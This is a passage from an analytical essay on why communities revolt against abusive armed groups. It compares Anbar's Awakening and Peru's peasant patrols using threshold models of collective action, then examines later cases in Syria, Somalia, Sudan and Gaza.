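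Outside Anbar, the clearest case of men who fought before the Americans paid them comes from Amiriyah, a Sunni district of western Baghdad. Dale Kuehl, who commanded the US battalion there, described it in *Testing Galula in Ameriyah*, a 2009 article in Military Review. At the end of May 2007, a local imam told him that fighters from the district were about to attack AQI and wanted the Americans to keep out of the way. They soon got into trouble and asked for help, which Kuehl sent before they had contracts with the Americans.

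Most of the 100,000 joined after that, when an American officer could offer a contract to almost any group willing to guard a road or a checkpoint. Some of these groups were new, but others, like the neighbourhood watch in Muqdadiyah, had been guarding their streets for months. Pay is a good explanation for why the movement grew so large in 2007 and 2008, but a weak one for why it began in 2006.

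### What reconstruction money did to violence

The best-known statistical evidence that American money reduced violence is *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, which Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2011. In their model, civilians know where the insurgents are and must decide whether to tell anyone. A government that repairs the water supply gives civilians a reason to want it to win, so more of them pass on information and the insurgents find it harder to mount attacks.

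To test this, Berman, Shapiro and Felter combined the incident log that Biddle and colleagues used with records of reconstruction spending in Iraq's districts, in half-year periods from 2004 to 2008. They looked at whether violence fell within a district when spending there rose, allowing for existing trends in violence. A simple comparison between districts would make spending look as if it caused the attacks, because officers spent most where they expected trouble.

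They found no clear benefit from spending before 2007. From 2007 on, each extra dollar per resident spent on the small projects that local commanders controlled was associated with about 1.6 fewer incidents per 100,000 people over six months. In a district of 200,000 people, that means about three fewer incidents for an extra $200,000.

The study measures the number of attacks, not the number of recruits, and its theory concerns civilians who inform quietly and stay at home, so it doesn't test whether wages made men fight AQI. The effect of the money is also hard to separate from the other changes of 2007, when troops were moving into small bases and Sunni groups across the country were changing sides. The study supports the idea that useful local spending can help an army that is already present, but it doesn't show whether Sattar's men would have fought without pay.

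### Fifteen days to form a patrol

In Peru, the federation of patrols at Pichiwillca was called the Defensa Civil Antisubversiva (DECAS). Its leader, Antonio Cárdenas, was 19 when it formed. *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)* dates its formation to June 1984, but Fumerton thinks the name and the single regional command came only after 1988. In both accounts, the villagers of Anchihuay and Chiquintirca had already formed the first bands on their own initiative, which Fumerton dates to the end of 1983. Each community then helped the next along the valley to organise, until the movement reached Pichiwillca.

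Early in 1984 an army officer arrived with orders to organise civilians against Shining Path. The commission's witnesses remembered him as Vic, and Fumerton calls him Major Rick. His team visited settlements that had no patrol and gave them fifteen days to form one. Soldiers registered everybody and appointed the leaders. Villages that had organised without being told to seem to have been allowed to elect their own.

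The patrols themselves used more violence than this. Men from Pichiwillca repeatedly raided settlements that had not organised. At Quimbiri they entered houses at night in balaclavas and took away young people they suspected of links with Shining Path. The young people's bodies later turned up in the river or in the open. Soldiers and police stationed across the river did nothing. Witnesses told the truth commission that DECAS had also carried out massacres to impose the patrols. Cárdenas denied it and blamed the accusations on Shining Path sympathisers, conceding only that some commanders might have committed "small excesses" in the valley.

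Patrols also fought each other. On 26 December 1984 a dispute at Rosario over who controlled the area left ten people dead. Three days later patrolmen killed about 22 peasants, also patrolmen, from several communities in La Mar. Hugo Huillca, a patrol leader from the valley, said nobody there could be neutral, because "they have already killed all those who were neutral".

DECAS, a peasant organisation, could also direct the state's violence against its rivals. After 1988 the head of the town patrol in Santa Rosa refused to join it. According to Roberto Córdova, a local researcher whom Fumerton interviewed, DECAS agents told the marines that the man was secretly working with Shining Path. Marines came to his house one night, forced him into an empty oil drum and drove off with it. Nobody saw him again, and DECAS took over the town's patrol.

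All this is strong evidence that compulsion spread the patrols. But patrols that had relied on outside pressure fared poorly without it. In the later 1980s the army largely stopped fighting in the area. By one count, soldiers and guerrillas clashed 33 times in La Mar in 1986 and not at all between May 1987 and May 1988. In the north of the valley, where patrols had started last and had depended most on nearby troops, Shining Path returned to more than seventy villages. Most settlements there were willing to give up their patrols if Shining Path would let them live.

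Pichiwillca, further south, kept its patrol. When Shining Path attacked in April 1988, hundreds of men from Anchihuay, one of the two communities where the patrol movement had started, came to its defence, along with a platoon of marines that happened to be camped nearby. Besides being pressured into forming patrols, the northern towns had sheltered many highland refugees, and their patrols lost men when those families went home. But all the patrols had lost the army's ammunition and support at the same time, and those that had begun by choice lasted better.

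Villages that had chosen to resist also used compulsion. Every able-bodied man had to stand guard, and a DECAS commander could have a man who disobeyed an order whipped until he bled. Some communities punished falling asleep on watch more heavily than rape. A village assembly may have wanted a patrol while many of its members hoped someone else would do it, so harsh discipline does not prove that an outsider had imposed the patrols.

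### Paying for full-time fighters

Most of the early DECAS fighters were unpaid farmers. Their operational commander from 1988 was Pompeyo Javier Rivera Terres, a schoolteacher and dental technician known as Comandante Huayhuaco. He told Fumerton that he used to send up to 3,000 men at a time into the hills, many of them untrained, and that some died when a comrade's gun went off by accident. The men who went were generally smallholders who wanted their land back. Labourers had less at stake, and those who went in their employer's place expected to be well paid.

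The patrols were ruining the valley, since men often spent more of the week on them than in their fields. Huayhuaco therefore picked 400 men and kept half of them on duty at a time. From 1990 each zone of the valley formed its own Comandos Especiales, trained units on a monthly salary. Paying them mainly let everyone else go back to farming and take turns guarding the village.

Families in the valley gave money and food every month, and levies on drug traffickers added to this. *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)* dates the first guns bought with those levies to well before any president armed DECAS, but Fumerton dates the alliance with the traffickers to the end of 1989, when the army's inactivity had left commanders looking for cash and arms. At Palmapampa the militia taxed flights carrying cocaine paste out of the valley, about five a month in 1993. Huayhuaco said he had turned the traffickers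 down and his rivals had not. He was not a neutral witness, because he had been convicted of possessing cocaine paste and those rivals had thrown him out of the organisation.

The dates matter because DECAS already controlled nearly the whole valley by the end of 1989. If Fumerton is right, coca money financed DECAS's expansion into the highlands and had nothing to do with the original revolt. Even if the commission is right, the traffickers were paying an organisation that already existed.

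The district of Tambo, in the highlands above the valley, best shows what this money achieved. In August 1989 some 200 DECAS men marched there, reorganised the village patrols and went home. Shining Path kept up its raids and executions, the local garrison stayed in its fort, and by the middle of 1991 most of the patrols had dissolved again. That September DECAS sent 53 of its paid men with orders to stay for a year. Coca growers in the valley paid them 200 nuevos soles each per month, and DECAS promised to replace any man who died.

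By October they had taken Qeqra, Shining Path's main base in the district, mainly by using informers to identify its local organisers. Within six weeks of their arrival, 26 village committees had a joint command. Its first coordinator came from Ccarhuapampa, the refugee settlement that had kept its own patrol going since 1983 without such a subsidy. The other villages had already been willing to organise in 1989 but could not keep it up. With money, they had experienced fighters who did not have to go home for the harvest.

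### The state's shotguns and the decrees of 1991

By comparison, the Peruvian state gave little support, and gave it late. At a rally of 8,000 peasants in Vinchos in August 1984, the general in charge of Ayacucho told the patrols that they had the right to defend themselves with whatever weapons they had. Some local commanders, mainly in the navy, supplied arms unofficially, but no president supplied any until 9 December 1989, when Alan García flew to Huayhuaco's village. Huayhuaco had been asking for 500 rifles, and García handed over shotguns, about 100 according to the truth commission and 200 according to Fumerton.

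Part of the army was openly hostile to the patrols. General Howard Rodríguez, who commanded the emergency zone, warned that armed peasants would become a parallel army and that Shining Path might infiltrate them. In August 1989 soldiers at Machente stopped a DECAS patrol on its way home and took the men's guns, cash, watches and shoes. Some of the men reached the next town without clothes. In the Tulumayo valley, where the army had refused to help, villagers ambushed a Shining Path column in March 1990 and killed nine people. They cut off the heads and carried them to the barracks in Huancayo to convince the soldiers that they meant to fight, which would not have been necessary if the army had created the patrols.

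President Alberto Fujimori changed the policy by decree in November 1991. Decree 740 authorised giving weapons to the patrols. Decree 741 recognised the patrols as self-defence committees, placed them under military control and allowed them to own shotguns. It also let young men count a year in a committee as their compulsory military service. Peasants' sons otherwise faced beatings, hunger and a posting far from home, and young patrolmen in Tambo told Fumerton that they liked the decree because it gave them an alternative to conscription.

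Decree 741 described the committees as having arisen "freely and spontaneously". Eight months earlier the army had forced one on Chuschi, the village where the war had begun in 1980, and the villagers had given in only after several of their elected leaders disappeared. The killings continued after the committees became legal. In September 1993 a patrol of Asháninka, an indigenous people of the central jungle, killed ten settlers near Pichanaki who had refused to organise.

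The number of committees was growing before the decrees. Fumerton cites fewer than 700 in five departments of the southern and central Andes in 1989 and more than 1,200 in 1991. The decrees came in mid-November 1991, so most of this increase must have preceded them. By 1997 the military counted about 2,500 committees with over 120,000 members in Ayacucho, Huancavelica and two districts of Cuzco. These regional figures are more useful than the armed forces' national total, which is inflated by the northern patrols.

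The Defence Ministry told the commission that the military had distributed 15,179 weapons nationwide. Even if all of them had gone to the 120,000 men in and around Ayacucho, there would have been only one for every eight men. The rest bought or made their own guns, or fought without any.

CDDRL's *The Recognition of Indigenous Peruvian Communities and Declining Violence*, a Stanford summary of research by the political scientist Michael Albertus, gives some support to the idea that the state was behind the committees. Communities with legal recognition from the government participated more in them, which the summary calls unsurprising because the state trained and funded many. But recognition also gave a community an elected board that could call assemblies and settle disputes. Chiquintirca gained recognition in 1951 and Anchihuay in 1952. Córdova told Fumerton that boards of this kind called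 villagers together to form the first patrols and elect their leaders. The higher participation could therefore reflect the villagers' own ability to organise.

Two decades after his first book, Fumerton (2024) concludes in *Las milicias de Ayacucho como agentes de reconstrucción y transformación social* that Ayacucho's earliest patrols were spontaneous, while many later ones formed at the urging of the military, which sometimes used coercion. He also considers state support crucial to keeping the patrols going. That seems a fair reading of the record, and it is close to what happened in Iraq, where people with their own reasons to fight began fighting first and the payroll grew afterwards.

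### Joining a patrol to be safe from the army

Soldiers may also have caused patrols to form without ordering it. In *State Violence and Wartime Civilian Agency* (2021), the political scientist Livia Schubiger links Peru's self-defence committees to earlier state violence. Her 2013 dissertation, on civil wars more generally, found that indiscriminate state violence against civilians leads local people to mobilise and take up arms, according to the citation for a prize the dissertation won (Kohler 2015, *SIAF Award Laudatio 2015*).

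Forming a patrol put villagers on the side of the army that had been killing them, but it was one of the few ways to make the soldiers stop. Fumerton reports that the army became less suspicious of villages that organised themselves, and less brutal towards them, while villages that refused risked punishment. He thinks peasants formed patrols to curb the army's violence as much as to keep Shining Path out. Most people in the south of the valley also believed the army was the stronger side. Huillca recalled an assembly where villagers openly debated whether to defend what they had or join Shining Path.

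If this is right, the number of peasant patrols overstates how many communities rebelled because of what Shining Path had done to them. A village that took up spears against Shining Path may have been more afraid of the army. This would also help explain why peasants sided with the state in areas where it had killed more people than Shining Path had.

Fear of the army does not make Shining Path's abuses irrelevant. Soldiers went where the party was active, so the villages that suffered most from one had often suffered from the other, and separating the two effects takes careful work. Fear of the army also explains why a village would form a patrol better than it explains why the men would fight hard, because villagers who only wanted to satisfy an officer could parade in the square and stay at home at night.

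The Huanta valley is evidence against the view that state violence alone produced the patrols. The marines tried to force its farmers into patrols in the early 1980s, and the farmers refused, even though repression was much bloodier then than later. They organised in large numbers at the end of the decade, under army orders, when the army had become less brutal and Shining Path more so. *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)* concludes that coercion was present throughout this second expansion, but that the patrols were also the peasants' own decision. Earlier army killings may have taught people what could happen to a village that stayed out, but they do not explain why the same valley refused in 1983 and agreed in 1990.

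### What money could buy

Drug money did not push people towards one side in particular, because traffickers bought protection from whoever was strong enough to provide it. In the Upper Huallaga valley, Peru's largest coca region, traffickers and coca farmers came to terms with Shining Path, and no patrols formed against it. In the Apurímac valley, traffickers paid DECAS because it had already won control there.

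AQI's payroll supports the same conclusion. Its members in Anbar ran great risks for much less than an ordinary household earned, so many of them must have had other reasons for joining, including fear, belief and loyalty to relatives. Some were poor enough that any payment mattered, and a better offer could tempt them away. But they could accept it only if they expected to survive afterwards, which in Ramadi depended on who controlled their street.

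Pay was also not enough to make some men fight away from home. The Desert Protectors had willingly taken wages to defend their own towns, but about a third of them quit when the job became ordinary soldiering.

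## Why most abused populations do not revolt

For many months before September 2006, Ramadi had a brutal armed group, resentful sheikhs, American soldiers and paid jobs in the police, yet for most of that time its people did not revolt. This is the usual outcome. The Islamic State, which AQI later became, ruled several million people in Iraq and Syria after 2014 and killed thousands of them, but outside armies had to drive it from Mosul, Raqqa and the other large cities it held. Some of its subjects supported it and many were afraid. But a population can also fail to revolt when nearly everyone in it wants to, because each person is waiting for others to go first.

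### Waiting for others to start

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out what happens when people wait in this way. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join a revolt before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone. The threshold depends on everything that makes joining attractive or dangerous, not only on hatred of the armed group. A furious woman with small children may have the same threshold as a mildly discontented man with nobody to look after.

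Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter and the riot ends. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

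Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the revolt stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds lie close to the average, only a handful of people ever join. As the spread widens, the number rises slowly to about six. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12, it jumps to nearly 100. Average anger has not changed, so even a perfect measurement of it would not have predicted the jump.

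People also hide what they think, which makes it harder for anyone to know how many would join. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory on this. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, separates the preference a person holds privately from the one that person shows in public. Showing the wrong preference brings punishment, while showing a false one is unpleasant in itself. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how strongly someone privately prefers the opposition, and S the share of public support they expect it to have. They side with it openly when

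A(S) + N(x) > B(1 − S) + N(1 − x),

where A and B are the social rewards for standing with the opposition and with the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the opposition's rewards grow and the government's shrink, so people with a weaker private dislike of the government begin to change sides. Each of them makes S larger for the next.

A small event can therefore bring down a ruler who looked secure the week before. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and he fell sixteen months later. His chief opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, had privately doubted that it could happen. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where people's silence had given governments they despised an "aura of invincibility". When pollsters asked East Germans a few months afterwards whether they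 had expected the revolution, about three quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Marine intelligence analysts seem to have made the same kind of mistake when they gave up on Anbar in an assessment written shortly before the Awakening. They could observe what people did under AQI but not what they would do if they thought others were about to revolt. Kuran wrote about revolutions against states and set prolonged civil wars aside, but people living under an armed group that kills suspected informers have, if anything, more reason to hide their views.

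His theory is also a reason to be careful with what people say after a revolt. Old grievances become safe to mention, and historians can assemble them into a story in which the revolt was bound to succeed. People who joined late have a motive to say they had always been opponents. Much of the evidence about Anbar and Ayacucho comes from interviews given after the revolts.

But hidden preferences are hard to check, so this theory needs separate evidence of what people privately think, as does the idea that grievances build up unseen. Kuran had confidential surveys from Eastern Europe. In Ayacucho, the evidence is the secret night meetings around Sacsamarca and the false alarms villagers used to chase off Shining Path's fighters.

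### How many companions a household needs

A small calculation shows how the four explanations of the revolts fit together. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a household joins a revolt if

g + w > L/(1 + n),

where g is its grievance against the armed group, w is any wage for fighting, L is the loss it would suffer if the group punished it alone, and n is the number of households already in revolt. The loss is divided by 1 + n because the group can punish only so many people, so the risk to each falls as more join.

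| Situation | g | w | L | Companions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| A wage of 5 | 20 | 5 | 100 | 4 |
| Protection that halves the loss | 20 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Abuse that doubles grievance and loss | 40 | 0 | 200 | 5 |

At the starting point, four companions would reduce the household's expected loss to 100/5 = 20, which only equals its grievance. A fifth would reduce the loss to about 17, and the household would join. For pay alone to lower the number of companions needed to two, the wage would have to be more than 13.

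The last row is the most useful for the argument about abuse. When an armed group becomes more violent, people hate it more, but they also have more to fear from it. More abuse therefore brings them closer to revolt only if it raises anger proportionally more than fear. This may explain why people in Ramadi stayed passive in the spring of 2006, even though AQI's murders gave them new reasons to fight it.

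Abuse can also make staying quiet dangerous. Suppose the group starts killing people who obey it, so a household expects to lose 30 even if it does nothing. That adds 30 to the left-hand side, and the household now needs two companions instead of five. Degregori's observation that peasants asked whether obedience kept them safe fits this case well.

Dividing the loss by 1 + n is the weakest part of the model. AQI targeted sheikhs in particular, so a sheikh's own risk hardly fell when more of his tribesmen joined. A group with enough men and artillery can also punish a whole town as easily as one family.

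Chance also affects whether people revolt. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) dropped Granovetter's assumption that people always act exactly at their thresholds, and gave each simulated person some probability of joining too early or too late. At the lower of the two noise levels used in most of the simulations, someone 20 percentage points short of their threshold still has nearly a 2 per cent chance of joining. In a crowd of 100, one or two people who join early can fill the gap that stopped Granovetter's second riot. In the simulations, a little randomness therefore made groups with a strong common interest more likely to act, and could start revolts that seemed to have no one to begin them.

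In the simulation, rebels can go home if nobody joins them, but a man who fires on an AQI checkpoint can't back out, and when AQI kills him, the next person becomes more cautious. Such accidents probably start revolts more easily against a government that hesitates to shoot than against a group that kills at once.

### Tribes, assemblies and churches

If every household in a village has the starting grievance of 20 and needs five companions to revolt, none will go first. But if six began together, each would have its five companions and all would be willing to continue. To do this, they need a way to coordinate and enough trust that the others will join.

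In Anbar the tribe could provide this, partly through the duty of revenge. A sheikh could also send all his men to join the police on the same day, so that none of them had to risk going first. The sheikhs knew each other, so one meeting could bring in several tribes.

Andean communities had assemblies, and *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)* quotes the minute book of a civil defence committee in the Ayacucho highlands. On 27 December 1984 its assembly voted unanimously to find out who had collaborated with the "terrorists" and have the guilty killed. The paper treats the entry as a sign of how completely the state had disappeared from the countryside. The vote would also have made it difficult for any household to tell Shining Path afterwards that it had taken no part. But unanimity in such a meeting is poor evidence of agreement, since people hide their preferences from rebels as well as from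 rulers, and a man who spoke against the motion might have been counted among the collaborators.

Churches could also help people organize. The evangelicals of Anchihuay, who had objected to robbing and killing for Shining Path, had their own leaders and met often. Further north, along the river Ene, the Franciscan priest Mariano Gagnon helped lead Asháninka villagers in attacks on Shining Path with small arms, spears, and bows and arrows.

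*Between Two Fires* (Zech, 2016), which describes Gagnon's part, also describes missionaries and villagers in Peru who gave aid to those in need and pressed for peace. A church helps people act together, but it may not lead them to fight. Zech, a political scientist, wanted to know why some Peruvian communities organised self-defence while others in similar danger did not. He used hundreds of testimonies from the truth commission's archive and nearly 200 interviews of his own, and accompanied present-day patrols in the mountains and jungle.

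Zech points first to the stories a community told about itself, its neighbours and the war. People were more likely to use violence where those stories made it seem legitimate. He also points to what he calls institutional capacity, meaning whether the community had institutions that could start and sustain collective action. Communities with the stories but little capacity tended to produce scattered acts by individuals, while those with both could produce large, lasting patrols. Zech contrasts this with explanations based on threat, power and opportunity, which don't easily explain why two villages facing the same armed men responded differently.

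Capacity seems the stronger half of the argument. It helps explain why the killings of early 1983 remained local and uncoordinated while the Anchihuay and Chiquintirca patrols spread down a whole valley. It is harder to show that the stories caused revolt, because most of the evidence about them dates from long after the fighting. People in a village that fought have good reason to remember the violence as justified, whatever they thought beforehand.

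Revolt depends on timing as well as organisation. *Third Actors and Civilian Agency* (Jentzsch 2022) proposes that communities form their own militias during a local stalemate in which one side holds a core area but is under constant threat there, the outlying areas keep changing hands, and both sides kill civilians indiscriminately. Neither obeying the stronger side nor joining its enemy makes anyone safer, so people try to protect themselves. This describes the Apurímac valley in 1984 well. It fits Ramadi badly, because AQI had close to complete control there in the summer of 2006 and the tribes joined a patron instead of staying independent of both sides.

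Once enough people in Ayacucho had turned against Shining Path, it weakened very quickly, if its own militant is to be believed. In the anonymous notebook of 1985, little more than a year after the first patrols set out from Chiquintirca and Anchihuay, the militant wrote that 90 per cent of the party's fighters had deserted or fallen into enemy hands. The patrols had also destroyed dozens of people's committees "in such a short time", the militant wrote, and made it hard for strangers to use the roads they controlled. Losing the roads would have mattered a great deal to a party whose organisers moved from village to village.

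The figure of 90 per cent needs caution. The militant did not say how many fighters there had been or which area he meant, and he counted deserters together with prisoners, who had not chosen to leave. He may have been explaining a local disaster to his superiors. The commission left its reference for the notebook unfinished, with a note to an editor to cite it as in another chapter. The figure is still worth using because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his enemies' success, and because his account of platoons handing over their commanders fits the threshold model. In a platoon where most men want to leave, each is safe only once he knows the others will not report him.

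### Five later cases

| Case | Abuse | Organisation | Patron | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheitat tribe against the Islamic State, Syria, 2014 | Killings, arrests, a broken agreement | Tribe, but most commanders had left | None | Defeat in 12 days, then massacre |
| Arab fighters leaving the Syrian Democratic Forces, January 2026 | Conscription, arrests, exclusion from power | Tribes and existing military units | New Syrian government | The force lost two provinces within days |
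| Clan militias against al-Shabaab, Somalia, from 2022 | Taxes during drought, forced recruitment, killings | Clans | Somali government, with US and Turkish air power | Large gains, then losses from 2023 on |
| Keikal's defection from the Rapid Support Forces, Sudan, 2024 | Looting and massacres, some while he held command | His own armed force | Sudanese army | He kept his force; villagers suffered reprisals |
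| Israeli-backed groups against Hamas, Gaza, 2025–26 | Beatings and killings of critics | Small bands, some with clan ties | Israel | No mass revolt |

### The Sheitat and the province of Deir ez-Zor

The Sheitat tribe lives in three towns on the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province, eastern Syria. *The Shaitat Massacre*, by Al-Alou and Allow, reconstructs the tribe's uprising against the Islamic State from nearly a hundred interviews and more than 150 documents. The tribe's brigades had fought the Islamic State for months before they accepted its terms on 8 July 2014. They agreed to give up their weapons, though they hid some. They had asked for jobs in the nearby oil fields, a local man in charge and no garrison. The Islamic State set up a base in one of the towns within a week of taking over.

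On 30 July an Islamic State patrol shot a man at his home in Abu Hamam, where he was on holiday from his job in Kuwait. The patrol then executed a 22-year-old neighbour who had come out with a gun, and mutilated his body in the market. Three of the patrol's eight men were Sheitat, and witnesses said they had a grudge against the man whose house they raided. SBS's *Syrian tribal revolt against Islamic State ignored, fueling resentment*, a Washington Post article based on survivors' accounts, describes a different beginning, in which fighters whipped a man for smoking and beheaded his brother for shooting at a patrol. In both versions, harm to particular families led the rest of the tribe to revolt.

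About 50 men attacked the Islamic State's base within hours. By evening there were around 100, and a week later about 250. Their early success also drew in people elsewhere. On 31 July the men took a neighbouring village with its residents' help. The next day the people of Sweidan burned the Islamic State's base there, and former rebels in Ashara drove the group's fighters from their checkpoint.

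This looks like the start of a cascade like those Granovetter described, and the Islamic State's commanders seem to have feared one. Al-Alou and Allow write that the commanders pulled some forces back on 2 August partly to leave the Sheitat a way out, because a full siege might have made the entire tribe rise. The Islamic State also retook Ashara that day. After it brought tanks and artillery from Iraq, beheaded civilians in the village of al-Jarzi and displayed the heads beside the main road, the neighbours' revolt went no further.

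The Sheitat were short of ammunition, and most of their commanders had left for Turkey or northern Syria after the July agreement. One village secretly sent them weapons. The Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad bombed some Islamic State positions, and leaflets signed by its armed forces urged people to fight on. A few fighters proposed raising the government's flag in the hope of air support, but most refused because they had spent years fighting Assad. The United States began bombing the Islamic State in Iraq on 8 August, in the second week of the battle, but did not help the Sheitat.

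Only about 23 Sheitat fighters died in the battle. The Islamic State killed most of its victims afterwards, when it searched for men from the three towns at checkpoints and in the schools where families had taken refuge. The Associated Press (2014) reported early death tolls ranging from 200 to 700. An association of victims' families has since listed 814 dead, but its count runs from January 2014 to August 2021 and so covers more than the massacre.

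On the first day of the revolt, an Islamic State cleric had ruled that everyone in the tribe was an apostate and that the group's fighters must kill them even if they submitted. Under such an order, rebelling alongside more people does not make anyone safer. Others also learned from this. One survivor told the Post that "when you see the world has abandoned you, you will do nothing about it".

The Sheitat rose because of the killings and the broken agreement, so the abuse view is right about how the revolt began. *The ISIS Massacre of the Sheitat Tribe in Der ez-Zor, August 2014* puts more weight on the competition among tribal militias for oil and other spoils of the war. That competition could explain why the brigades fought in the spring, but by July most of the commanders who stood to gain had gone. The defeat fits the protection view best, though it is not a clean test of that view.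 The tribe lacked a patron, but it had also lost its commanders and most of its weapons, and the Islamic State of 2014 was far stronger than AQI had been in 2006.

After the massacre, some Sheitat joined Assad's side and others joined the Syrian Democratic Forces, according to the Middle East Institute. The latter, the Kurdish-led force that the United States backed against the Islamic State, came to govern the tribe's part of Deir ez-Zor. It treated people far less harshly than the Islamic State had, but Arabs there resented its conscription, its arrests and Kurdish commanders' control of the province's oil. In August 2023, after it arrested a prominent Arab commander, tribesmen seized several towns. The United States kept supporting the Syrian Democratic Forces, no other strong patron backed the tribesmen, and the force retook the towns within about two weeks.

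The result was different in January 2026. Assad had fallen in December 2024, and the new government in Damascus was now attacking the Syrian Democratic Forces. Arab fighters left their units, tribesmen took over towns and oil fields, and on 18 January the force's commander agreed to hand over Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor provinces. By August the families of the Sheitat dead could hold their twelfth-anniversary commemoration in Abu Hamam, and Syria's state news agency covered it (Almahmoud 2026, *فعالية بريف دير الزور الشرقي إحياء لذكرى مجزرة الشعيطات*).

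The tribes and their grievances were much the same in 2023 and 2026. By 2026, however, a government army that the fighters could join had arrived, and American support for the Syrian Democratic Forces had weakened. This is good evidence for the protection view and for Christia's claim that alliances follow power. Extra cruelty does not explain the change, and pay does not either, since the men who left had been drawing wages from the force they abandoned. Some probably had no strong feelings about either side and wanted to be with the winner, which is how thresholds would produce such a quick collapse.

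### Somalia's clan militias

Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, had controlled much of the countryside in central Somalia for over a decade when clan militias known as the Macawiisley rose against it in the Hiiraan region in 2022. Al-Shabaab taxed herds and harvests and took boys as recruits, and it kept up these demands through a severe drought. It burned homes and destroyed wells in places that resisted. In September 2022 its fighters killed about 20 people on a road in Hiiraan and burned the trucks carrying their food.

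Clans had fought al-Shabaab before without much success. This time a newly elected president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, sent soldiers and ammunition to help them, and US and Turkish drones struck al-Shabaab. By January 2023 the clans and the army had taken large parts of central Somalia. The advance stalled that August, when al-Shabaab overran an army base and troops abandoned several towns. In February 2025 al-Shabaab began a major counter-offensive. In April it retook Adan Yabaal, a town it had lost in 2022, and in July it took several towns in Hiiraan.

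Al-Shabaab has continued to advance. In November 2026, WardheerNews' *Al-Shabaab Advances in Hiiraan Expose Somalia’s Deepening Security and Political Crisis* (2026) reported that the group had made new gains in Hiiraan, the region that had once led the fight against it, and that morale in the army was poor. Its opponents were also divided. Kaab TV's *Beledweyne Tensions Escalate as Macawiisley and Hirshabelle Forces Face Off* (2026) reported that at the beginning of the month, Macawiisley and the forces of Hirshabelle, the federal state that includes Hiiraan, were facing each other in the regional capital. Two weeks later, Kaab TV's *More Than 10 Reported Killed in Clan Fighting in Middle Shabelle* (2026) described clashes between two clan militias in the neighbouring region.

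Both the growth and the decline of the revolt in Somalia support the protection view. The revolt spread when the army and its foreign partners were beside the clans, and it shrank when they could not hold the territory they had taken. Somalia also shows the limits of organising by kinship. A clan can mobilise its own men very quickly, but it may have an old quarrel with a neighbouring clan, and al-Shabaab gains from every fight between them.

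Abuse has continued, but there has been no new uprising on the scale of 2022. In western Middle Shabelle, al-Shabaab was still demanding religious levies from residents and a charge on farmers' harvests, according to a Somali military statement in allAfrica's *Somali Danab Commandos Launch Security Operations in Middle Shabelle Against Al-Shabaab Extortion* (2026). A farmer there has to consider who will protect him next year as well as who is there today. Garowe Online's *As foreign troops withdraw from Somalia, could al-Shabab take over?* (2026) reported that foreign troops are leaving and that the United States, after first announcing cuts, extended its funding for the UN office that supports operations in Somalia by only one year.

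### A commander's defection in Sudan

Abu Aqla Keikal, who led a militia in central Sudan called the Sudan Shield Forces, changed sides twice in fifteen months. In August 2023 he joined the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army. That December the group captured most of the farming state of Gezira and put him in command there. Its fighters looted the state and killed villagers. On 20 October 2024 the army announced that Keikal had defected to it with some of his men.

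The Rapid Support Forces attacked villages in eastern Gezira, Keikal's home area, almost at once. Activists counted 124 dead in the village of al-Sireha alone on 25 October, and more than 100,000 people fled within weeks. The army had welcomed Keikal but had too few troops nearby to protect the people his former allies would blame. In January 2025 the army recaptured Wad Madani, the state capital, with help from Keikal's forces. Human Rights Watch found that his forces had killed at least 26 people in an attack on another village, Taiba, that month, and the European Union later imposed sanctions on him.

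Keikal is the clearest example among the five of a leader changing patrons. He had held command during the abuses, so they can hardly be the main reason he left, though outsiders can only guess at his motives. Most of the people who suffered for his decision had no part in it, so this was not mass side-switching either. In the household model's terms, they faced the loss while he had an army to protect him. His case is a reason to be cautious about treating a leader's defection as his community's choice.

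### Israel's allies in Gaza

Many people in Gaza had reason to be angry with Hamas by 2025. In March that year, hundreds marched in the northern town of Beit Lahia and called on Hamas to give up power. The family of one young protester said that Hamas gunmen then abducted and killed him, and the protests faded.

By then, anyone who wanted to fight Hamas could find a backer. In June 2025 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed that Israel was supporting armed clans opposed to Hamas. The best known group was Yasser Abu Shabab's Popular Forces, near Rafah. Aid workers had accused its men of looting food convoys. Similar groups appeared near Khan Younis and Gaza City. After a ceasefire began that October, they stayed mostly in the part of Gaza that Israeli troops still held, while Hamas killed rivals and suspected collaborators elsewhere. Abu Shabab died in December in a clash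 that his group blamed on a local family dispute. His deputy took over, and the groups remained small.

They had weapons, supplies and some protection, which is most of what Sattar received from the Americans. But Israel's war had killed tens of thousands of people in Gaza, and joining its allies disgraced one's family. Abu Shabab's relatives disowned him. The household model leaves out this disgrace and includes only punishment by the armed group. The disgrace is a matter of degree, since US forces had also killed people in Anbar and the sheikhs were still able to defend the alliance to their followers. The Sheitat who refused to raise Assad's flag, even as their ammunition ran out, had made a similar judgement about a patron.

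Gaza is some evidence that outside weapons and money can produce a militia, but the same money did not lead to a revolt. Israel could protect only people who moved behind its lines, and those who moved could no longer win over their neighbours.

### Revolts that never became famous

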